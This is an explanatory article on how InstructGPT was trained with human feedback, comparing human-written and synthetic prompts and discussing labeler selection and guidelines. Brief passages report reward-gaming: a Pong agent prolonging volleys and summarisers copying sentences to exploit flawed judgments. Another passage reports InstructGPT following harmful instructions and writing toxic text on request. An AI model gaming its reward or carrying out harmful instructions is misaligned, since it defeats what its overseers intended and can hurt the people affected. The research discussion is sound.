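# Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback: the InstructGPT method and the case for human-written data

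## What a pretrained model lacks and how InstructGPT supplies it

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI built to follow written instructions. OpenAI released the first of them to customers in beta in early 2021. It started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and applies it to models of three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method soon reached a much wider public through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

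About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking for InstructGPT. Models can now do much of that work, including inventing requests, answering them and judging the answers. How much still needs a person varies by task, and the tasks are easier to tell apart once it is clear what the training had to fix.

### Predicting text and doing what someone asks

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast collection of documents and adjust its parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a document of *m* tokens, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the quantity to minimise as

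$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

where π is the probability that the model gave to token x_j after the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds about 0.11. Meta's Llama 3 went through more than 15 trillion tokens of this.

Training pushes the model towards whatever text is likely to come next, and nothing in the formula refers to a request. In a document, the text after a question is often not an answer. In Lambert's example, a question about the capital of France may be part of a quiz, so a pretrained model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

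Ouyang and colleagues show GPT-3 doing much the same thing. The prompt (the text given to the model) asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, none of which mentioned a frog, including one about a child curious about the games of the gods. This is a sensible prediction, since a sheet of writing exercises looks like that, but it is useless to someone who asked for a story. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began a story about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine.

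The researchers chose this prompt to show the difference but did not hand-pick the outputs, so it illustrates the failure without measuring how common it was. They also concede that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. GPT-3 already had much of the ability, and users had found ways to get at it by writing a request as an unfinished document. In one of the paper's schematic examples, the prompt describes a second grader asking a parent what a passage means, gives the passage, and ends with a line introducing the parent's plain rephrasing, which the model only has to continue. Two of the authors also held a contest, spending an hour each, to find the best text to put before a user's prompt so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. The added text helped, but a person who wants a story should not have to work out what kind of web page would contain one.

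### The three steps

One prompt in the paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The researchers made it up to resemble what OpenAI's customers typed in. It is a good test case because it has no single right answer and no program could check a response. InstructGPT's training would handle it in three steps.

1. A labeler, meaning a person paid to write answers or judge outputs for training, writes a good answer to the prompt: a demonstration. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of these, still by next-token prediction, so that an answer became the likely continuation of a request. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

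2. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, records that one output beat another. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences and express them as a single score for any answer.

3. The model answers further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher scores. A deduction from the reward, the KL penalty, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Labelers take no part in this step.

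Training a model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can repeat the process by having labelers compare outputs of the improved model, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from SFT models.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already given three reasons not to stop after training on demonstrations. Next-token training does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Finally, in use the model has to continue from its own earlier words, which can lead it to text unlike anything in its training data.

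The career prompt illustrates the first of these problems. Suppose the labeler's demonstration lists five ideas. An answer that repeats four of them word for word and then stops is very close to the demonstration, but it fails the instruction. An answer with five ideas not in the demonstration may be just as good as the labeler's, but SFT on that demonstration doesn't train the model to produce it. A labeler comparing the two answers can prefer the complete one.

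### From simulated robots to summaries

The idea of training on human comparisons came from research on robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the choices, and the system trained on that reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons, the system performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On Atari, with 5,500 human comparisons, the method did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

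More strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, even though no one had a reward function for it. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of human work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

They also ran into a lasting problem. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward covered only part of what mattered. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same volley going endlessly. People had judged only its early behaviour, which was a poor guide to how it should behave later. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations before the comparisons, so the system first imitated the demonstrations and then improved on them with a learned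 reward. InstructGPT follows the same order.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Five thousand human choices were enough to train the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, though labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people.

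The likely explanation is that the researchers told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are rarely inaccurate. Some labelers may also have looked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The optimisation worked, but the judgments it was optimising for were flawed.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the labelers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained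 only to imitate the human-written ones. Some of the advantage of the feedback-trained models came from writing longer summaries. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

InstructGPT uses nearly the same method as the 2020 summarization paper, and four people, including Long Ouyang, worked on both, but InstructGPT applies the method to a wider range of tasks. Most of the new prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's web interface for trying out its models. Labelers classified 45.6 percent of the prompts as requests to generate text, 12.4 percent as open questions, 11.2 percent as brainstorming, 8.4 percent as chat and only 4.2 percent as summarization. A single reward model scored outputs for all of these tasks, and it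 worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Covering a wide range of tasks made it harder to define a good response. Researchers can write a page on what makes a summary good and hold labelers to it, but it is much harder to do this for advice on regaining enthusiasm for a career. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone, and they acknowledge that labelers could misread it. For example, a labeler does not know whether the career is in nursing or accountancy, or what the person has already tried.

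### The method in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers all the training that comes after pretraining. Another part is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches or code passes its tests (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Some developers need nothing else after SFT. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that it left out RLHF because every training prompt has an unambiguous check, so a reward model would only add noise. NVIDIA kept RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), as a separate stage after the checkable tasks, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. A third part is distillation, in which a model learns from stronger or more specialised ones; *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline with several specialised teachers. In October 2026, *Nemotron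 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported an "alignment teacher" for chat, trained mainly by RLHF on a mix that included newly collected preference data. The career prompt still falls under RLHF, because a program can't check the answers to it.

### Four things people can supply

A single training example can mix human data with synthetic data, meaning prompts, answers or judgments produced by a model. Even in InstructGPT, the standard example of learning from human feedback, a customer or labeler wrote the prompt for each comparison, a model wrote the answers and a labeler ranked them. So the question of whether a model learned from human or synthetic data has to be asked separately for each of the four things that people can supply.

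People can supply prompts. A model can generate any number of plausible requests, but someone still has to find out what users really want to ask.

People can supply demonstrations, though this is the role in which models have replaced them most. Zeng and colleagues define a demonstration in a way that allows the expert who writes it to be a person or a strong model. The open recipe Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them synthetic. Lambert thinks large synthetic datasets now work best for this step on most tasks.

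Two kinds of model can supply judgments in place of a person. A reward model like InstructGPT's extends judgments that labelers have already made to answers they never saw. With AI feedback, a model makes the judgments instead of labelers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges outputs against written principles. Success with synthetic demonstrations does not settle whether AI feedback works, because writing five sensible career ideas is a different skill from telling which of two lists a discouraged person would find more useful.

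Finally, people can supply replies in conversation. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did not use these, because each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score. The user who asked for the five ideas might well reply that the third was good but that the other four assumed they could afford to quit. The labeler who ranked the answers could not have known this about the user's situation.

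## Gathering prompts from users, labelers and models

OpenAI needed example instructions to train a model to follow them, but its customers were not yet writing many. Most still gave GPT-3 unfinished documents to continue, so Ouyang and colleagues paid labelers to write prompts.

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. For a plain prompt, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For a few-shot prompt, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. If the instruction was to give the sentiment of a tweet, and the labeler supplied five tweets marked positive or negative, the researchers could make five training prompts, each showing four marked tweets and asking about the remaining one. User-based prompts drew on the uses people mentioned when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' anonymity, one labeler read the applications and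 wrote vague task descriptions without identifying details, and labelers then wrote prompts for those tasks.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on labelers' answers to these prompts and put it in the Playground, its web page for trying out models. Customers could now give a model instructions, and they supplied the prompts for most of the project. The researchers used only prompts typed into the Playground, not traffic from finished products, because informed consent was easier to get there. Each time a customer switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed a message explaining that it could train future models on their prompts.

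Logs like these are repetitive. A company testing a product idea may send the same long preamble hundreds of times and change only the last line. The researchers removed duplicates by checking for prompts with a long shared opening, and kept at most 200 prompts from each user. They also divided the data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could score well just by learning one customer's template. They also screened the training prompts for personal information.

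Data collected from users still contains repeated prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large sets of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so it grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept no more than five from each group.

InstructGPT's training prompts came to about 13,000 for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning:

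| Use in training | Written by labelers | Typed by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89 percent of the prompts used in the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, but none of those used in the last stage, reinforcement learning. Their 11,295 fine-tuning prompts cover fewer than 11,295 tasks, because many repeat the same instruction with different worked examples.

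The labelers' prompts were longer than the customers', with a median of 324 tokens against 67, probably because they contained so many worked examples. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9 percent of the demonstration prompts and in 6.9 percent of the comparison prompts, which came mostly from customers. This difference may exist because people paid to invent tasks don't think of sensitive ones.

Leaving a type of prompt out of the training data can make the model worse at handling it. InstructGPT tended to answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because the training set had few such questions. But the model could also answer questions about computer code and follow some instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training data. So the prompts don't have to cover everything, but it is hard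 to tell in advance which omissions will matter.

### Academic tasks as a substitute

OpenAI could have avoided most of the work of gathering prompts by using existing large collections of published language-processing datasets, in which researchers had attached a written instruction to each task. Two of the best known were FLAN and T0. To test this alternative, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN model's 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 percent.

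The researchers argue that academic datasets favour tasks a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The researchers also say it is hard to make academic datasets as varied as real users' inputs.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning and the other two models had not. The SFT baseline is a fairer comparison because it had learned only from demonstrations. The FLAN model's output beat the baseline's 29.8 percent of the time, and the T0 model's output did so 26.8 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as "slightly worse", which seems too mild for models that lost about seven times out of ten.

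Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Labelers had written the baseline's training answers to suit OpenAI's guidelines, while the academic collections used whatever answers their tasks required. The test prompts came from the Playground, so they resembled some of the baseline's training data. And since labelers had written most of the baseline's prompts, the result can't show that prompts have to come from users. It does show that training on about 13,000 prompts written with practical uses in mind, with answers to match, served OpenAI's customers better than training on a million examples of tasks that researchers can easily score.

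### Asking a model for the prompts

Models can also write prompts. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model generates new instructions from a small set of human-written ones. Alpaca, a Stanford project, used this method with one of OpenAI's models to turn 175 seed tasks into 52,000 instructions.

The request to the model can be simple. For its baseline, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tells the model to study a few examples, work out their style and difficulty, and write a given number of new instructions that are similar but not duplicates.

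Prompts generated this way tend to resemble the seeds, so seeds that leave out career advice are unlikely to produce much of it. Models also tend to write prompts as a careful person would write a brief. A model has to be told to write one like "who are the indiginous people of New Zealand?", a sample that OpenAI's researchers made up for their paper, with the misspelling and no capital letter. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes how synthetic requests for books collapsed into a narrow range that no longer resembled the variety of real ones. The remedy was to set the characteristics of each prompt before generating it, with about 30 percent short and realistic, 60 percent of medium length and 10 percent long and structured.

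Magpie, a later method, needs no seeds. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, where a marker precedes each user message. Magpie gives the model only the layout up to and including that marker. Since the model is still a text predictor, it continues with the sort of message a user would be likely to send. It then answers that message, which completes a training example. Repeating this produces hundreds of thousands of different requests that nobody has to write. People still influence these requests indirectly, because the model presumably learned what users ask from conversations that people took part in.

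### Human prompts against generated ones

Models trained on Magpie's data did so well that some researchers began to wonder whether human-written prompts were still useful. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between the public and 25 chatbots. They removed the conversations flagged as toxic, which left 732,392, then took the first message from each and removed duplicates, which left 453,889 human prompts.

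They discarded the chatbots' original replies and had two newer open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Google's Gemma-2-27B, answer every prompt. They then fine-tuned four smaller pretrained models on the resulting data and compared them on MT-Bench with the same models fine-tuned on Magpie data. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

When Llama-3.1-405B wrote the answers, three of the four models scored higher with the human prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.82, against 6.40 with the strongest Magpie set. Gemma-2-9B scored 6.79 against 6.47, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.10 against 5.61. The exception was OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored 6.49 with the human prompts and 6.85 with Magpie's. With the human prompts, it did better on the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on the second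 (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contained conversations of several turns, while theirs contained only single exchanges. That could explain the second-turn result, but it is also a real advantage of the Magpie data, because users do send follow-up messages.

The human set was larger than any of the Magpie sets, so the researchers ran three more comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B with equal numbers of examples:

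| Examples in each set | Model that answered Magpie's prompts | Model that answered the human prompts | Score with Magpie's prompts | Score with human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The comparison with 300,000 examples is weak evidence about the prompts. A much larger model answered the human ones, and even so the gap is only 0.14, when scores varied by around 0.1 between repeated runs of the test. In the other two comparisons, the same model answered both sets, and the human prompts led by 0.59 and 0.68. Ma and colleagues conclude that the difference "arises solely from differences in the instructions".

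That is a little too strong. To reduce their dataset, they had a model score the examples and kept the best 49,052 with human prompts, or about the top 11 percent. They followed Magpie's own filtering procedure, but having more examples to choose from is itself an advantage. A random sample of the same size would have shown whether selection explained the result, but they don't report one. For the Gemma pair, at least, selection can't explain the whole difference, because the full, unselected set of human prompts also beat Magpie, by 6.40 to 5.82, though with more than twice as many examples.

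This result supports using human-written prompts, not human data in general, since models wrote all the answers and GPT-4 did the judging. The largest difference in the study comes from replacing the replies chatbots gave in 2023 with newer ones. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from the LMSYS conversations with their original replies, it scored about 4.1, even when a model picked the best reply available for each prompt. New answers raised the score to 6.82, a gain of more than 2.5, compared with a difference of roughly 0.6 from changing who wrote the prompts.

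### Prompts built from web pages

Magpie gives the model almost no input, so weak results from Magpie don't count against all generated prompts. Zhu and colleagues give the model much more. Their idea is that a real request comes from a particular person with a reason for asking, and that a web page can suggest both the person and the reason.

SynthQuestions is a dataset of a million prompts written by a model. To build it, researchers first collected 1.92 million conversations from seven existing datasets, nearly all of them gathered from people. They removed incomplete, non-English and near-duplicate conversations, which left 690,000, and then used a model to pick out the 29,000 most demanding requests. For each of these, they found a related web page and had a model describe who might have made the request and why. They used the results as worked examples for the reverse process, in which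 a model was given a new page, made up a user and a motive, and then wrote what that user would ask. From a medical abstract on testing thyroid nodules, for instance, the model made up a researcher developing a diagnostic tool and wrote a detailed question about how to design one that avoids the faults of existing tests.

Llama-3-8B scored 18.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 when fine-tuned on SynthQuestions and 14.6 percent when fine-tuned on WildChat. The benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and corrects for length. As in the LMSYS experiment, the gap is partly due to old answers, because WildChat comes with the replies that ChatGPT gave in 2023 and 2024.

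Zhu and colleagues also tried leaving out the web pages and asking a model for new prompts in the style of the 29,000 human ones, which is Self-Instruct with excellent seeds. With 100,000 prompts of each kind, the score fell from 15.6 to under 11, so the pages matter a lot. But fine-tuning on the 29,000 human requests alone gave 16.8, only two points below the score from a million synthetic ones. The human requests were carefully chosen, and the synthetic method used them as its examples throughout.

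Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, use only web pages, with no human-written seeds. For two thirds of the examples, a model writes a request to rework a page, and the page and request together form the prompt. For the rest, the model writes a question the page might answer, drafts a reply and corrects it against the page. Producing 100,000 examples with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost $38.57.

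They also ran one of the better-controlled comparisons. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 100,000 prompts from each source, then trained Llama-3-8B on each resulting dataset. Averaged over four tests of instruction following, the model scored 29.95 with Magpie's prompts, 31.29 with a mixture from existing datasets, and 33.71 with the web-based prompts. The best score at that size was 35.60, with half the prompts from the existing datasets and half from the web. The mixture from existing datasets includes some older synthetic data, so it isn't a pure sample of human requests. Still, replacing half of the web-based synthetic prompts with prompts from older datasets raised the score by almost two points, which suggests that synthetic prompts don't make all other prompts redundant.

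Jiang and colleagues think that the existing prompts were broader and the web-based ones harder. The usual statistics show little difference in breadth. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) measures it by converting 10,000 instructions from each dataset into vectors, averaging the similarity of every pair and subtracting the result from one. The web-based prompts and WildChat both scored 0.93, and Magpie scored 0.92. But this measure doesn't show whether prompts differ in the ways that users' requests do. A model also rated synthetic prompts as generally more difficult than human ones. Difficult prompts are useful for training, though a lot of what people ask is easy.

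*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) combines the two sources more closely. It collected about 21.5 million queries, mostly from search engines, forums and chat logs, and turned them into some 18 million templates by replacing the specifics with blanks. The career prompt might become a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for some activity. The method then finds a web page, perhaps one about burnout among teachers, that could fill the blank and supply an answer. It takes at least 80 percent of the answer from that page.

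Patel and colleagues trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on this material. They compared them with models trained on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same web pages by another model, which had been trained on academic datasets. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers of the models trained on users' queries as better 68 percent of the time. As in the comparison with FLAN and T0, it helped to start from things that people have actually asked, though here both sets of training data were synthetic. Filtering out poor examples improved the results further and may explain some of the advantage. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a large model.

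Other results from 2026 favour fully synthetic data, though none of them tests prompts alone. *HSS-Synth* (2026) reports that 230,000 synthetic examples for the humanities and social sciences beat 14 open datasets on average and brought the pretrained Qwen3-8B almost level with its official chat version. *It's All Training* (2026) replaces the entire pretraining corpus with synthetic text, and the resulting 600-million-parameter model beat equivalent models trained on web text by 11 to 17 points. However, this replacement changes the facts, answers and format along with the requests.

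Developers who have real user messages still use them. The main fine-tuning set in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) pairs 300,000 opening messages from WildChat with answers by a Qwen model. The LMSYS experiment similarly paired user prompts with model answers.

### Permission, privacy and missing requests

OpenAI's pop-up message notified the customers who wrote prompts, but a prompt may also contain other people's words. For example, one illustrative prompt in the InstructGPT paper includes an email the customer received and asks for a detailed reply. The sender of that email never saw the pop-up. Screening for personal information helps, but names are easier to detect than private stories.

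Public collections face the same difficulty, with the added problem that anyone can download them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes how WildChat collected a million conversations from people who had opted in, along with each person's approximate location and scrambled IP address. Researchers can use these details to follow the same user over time, which is valuable but also calls for caution. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes much less of this information and masks identifying details in its prompts.

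Generating prompts from web pages mainly shifts the consent problem from users to the people who wrote the pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose writing is in web datasets don't know it is there. WildChat users, by contrast, gave some form of consent.

Prompts collected from users leave out people who don't use the system. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and about 96 percent of the prompts were in English. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew on visitors to a chatbot demonstration and a site for comparing chatbots, who are probably keener on the technology than most people. Ma and colleagues used a translation program to adapt their prompts for Japanese. The models trained on them followed Japanese instructions well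 but were weak on Japanese history and social customs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to too little Japanese text in pretraining, which translated prompts could not have made up for. But the translated prompts were also originally written by people using English, so they leave out questions that only someone living in Japan would need to ask.

Developers also remove requests on purpose. Filtering out toxic conversations removes some abuse, but also some messages from people who are angry or in distress. Selecting for difficulty removes much more. Zhu and colleagues kept a human request only if it met all seven criteria, which include specialist knowledge, several levels of complexity and a need for technical accuracy. A request like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" would almost certainly have been excluded.

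## Choosing labelers and writing their instructions

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeling work. The prompts covered almost anything a customer might type, and some were violent, sexual or political. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted people who would notice when a text could hurt someone, including someone unlike themselves. They screened candidates in four ways:

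- Candidates marked which prompts and answers could arouse strong negative feelings, and the researchers checked the marks against their own.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
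- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many of them.

The researchers looked for 75 percent agreement on the flagging and the ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choices from anonymised results. Selecting for agreement with researchers is a sensible way to weed out careless candidates, but it also weeds out careful ones who see things differently, such as someone who thinks a person bored with their career needs blunt advice more than encouragement.

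The researchers kept the team of labelers small so they could stay in close contact with it. They trained each labeler at the start and, as in the 2020 summarization project, answered questions in a shared chat room.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. Only three were 45 or older, and none had reached 65, so few of them could speak from experience about losing enthusiasm late in a career.

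### What the guidelines asked for

The researchers revised their instructions to labelers as they found gaps and contradictions. They published the version they wrote for the final evaluation, in which they asked labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word mostly through examples.

A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If the user wants a polite reply to an email, it doesn't add made-up details, such as that they are free next weekend. A truthful summary adds nothing to its source. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output says that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear." Harmless outputs avoid insults, sexual or violent content that nobody requested, and bad real-world advice.

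These aims can conflict, so the researchers told labelers to rank the more truthful and harmless output higher for most tasks. Labelers were to prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not involve a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

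Suppose two outputs answer the request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Output A gives five specific ideas, such as asking to spend one afternoon a week on another team's project, but it also claims without evidence that most people feel better within a month. Output B contains nothing false, but it only suggests things like resting, setting goals and staying positive. A ranks higher, even though B is more truthful and truthfulness usually takes priority, because A is much more helpful, its unsupported claim is minor, and career advice is not on the list of high-stakes matters.

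If the user had added that they can't get out of bed and have stopped seeing friends, the request would be close to therapy, so the exception would no longer apply and B would rank higher, although neither output is much good. B would also win if A had urged the user to resign at once because new jobs are easy to find, since that error is not slight. The rule narrows the choice, but labelers still have to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly", and two careful people could disagree.

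### Different priorities in training and testing

When labelers produced the training data, the researchers instead told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed the order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about".

The researchers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness in training because the reverse would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right requests to refuse vary between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent ones. They left decisions about refusals for later work.

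As a result, OpenAI trained InstructGPT towards one standard and tested it against another, so the final win rates don't show exactly how well the model learned the first. It still did well, which suggests the two standards usually favour the same answer. Where they differ, the model tends to follow its training. It usually carries out an instruction even when the result could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A better training algorithm would not have solved this, because the labelers' choices did little to reward refusals.

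Smaller points in the instructions can also affect the model's answers. The researchers asked labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that their instruction partly caused this hedging.

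At first, the researchers asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but answering required too much guessing about how someone might use it. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output insulted a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

### What agreement rates hide

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who skipped the screening and produced no training data. They agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so the screening did not produce a team that agreed more often. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the two groups may have judged different outputs, and some pairs of outputs are easier to tell apart than others.

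To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons. An agreement rate of about 73 percent means that a second labeler would have disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, but it doesn't show why. Leaving ties aside, suppose that for every comparison a share *p* of labelers prefers the more popular output. Two labelers chosen at random then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which comes to 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84. In that case, every comparison has a clear favourite and a few labelers miss it or have unusual tastes. But the same rate would also result if labelers were unanimous on 45 percent of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55 percent.

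If labelers disagree because some make mistakes, collecting more labels and taking the majority would clean up the data. If they disagree because their preferences differ, the majority on many prompts would depend on who happened to answer. With only one label per comparison, the data can't show whether labelers share a preference or are evenly split. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the average preference may be the wrong target even when it is known. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

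### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues trace InstructGPT's behaviour to several groups of people and avoid claiming that it learned "human values". The labelers supplied the demonstrations and rankings. The researchers picked labelers who tended to agree with them, wrote the guidelines, and settled hard cases in the chat room. OpenAI's customers decided what the prompts were about, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people talking for as long as possible. For most of the project, these customers came from OpenAI's waiting list.

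One experiment suggests that the choice of individual labelers mattered less than this might imply. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the excluded group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in the training data. But all five groups came from the same vendors, passed the same screening and followed the same guidelines, so the result provides little evidence about people outside that pool.

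### Asking a wider group

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to reach such people. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects and, unlike OpenAI, gave them no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

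The models' ranking depended on who was asked. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Some of this variation may be noise, since the order of the top ten models changed considerably between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American was at least as well off as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white Americans were worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside other models.

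PRISM's participants all spoke English, and they were more Western and educated than the world at large. In 2025, Meta released a larger dataset called Community Alignment, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
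| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | None | 2,582 |

The repeated prompts help with the problem of single labels because they show where people disagree. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons.

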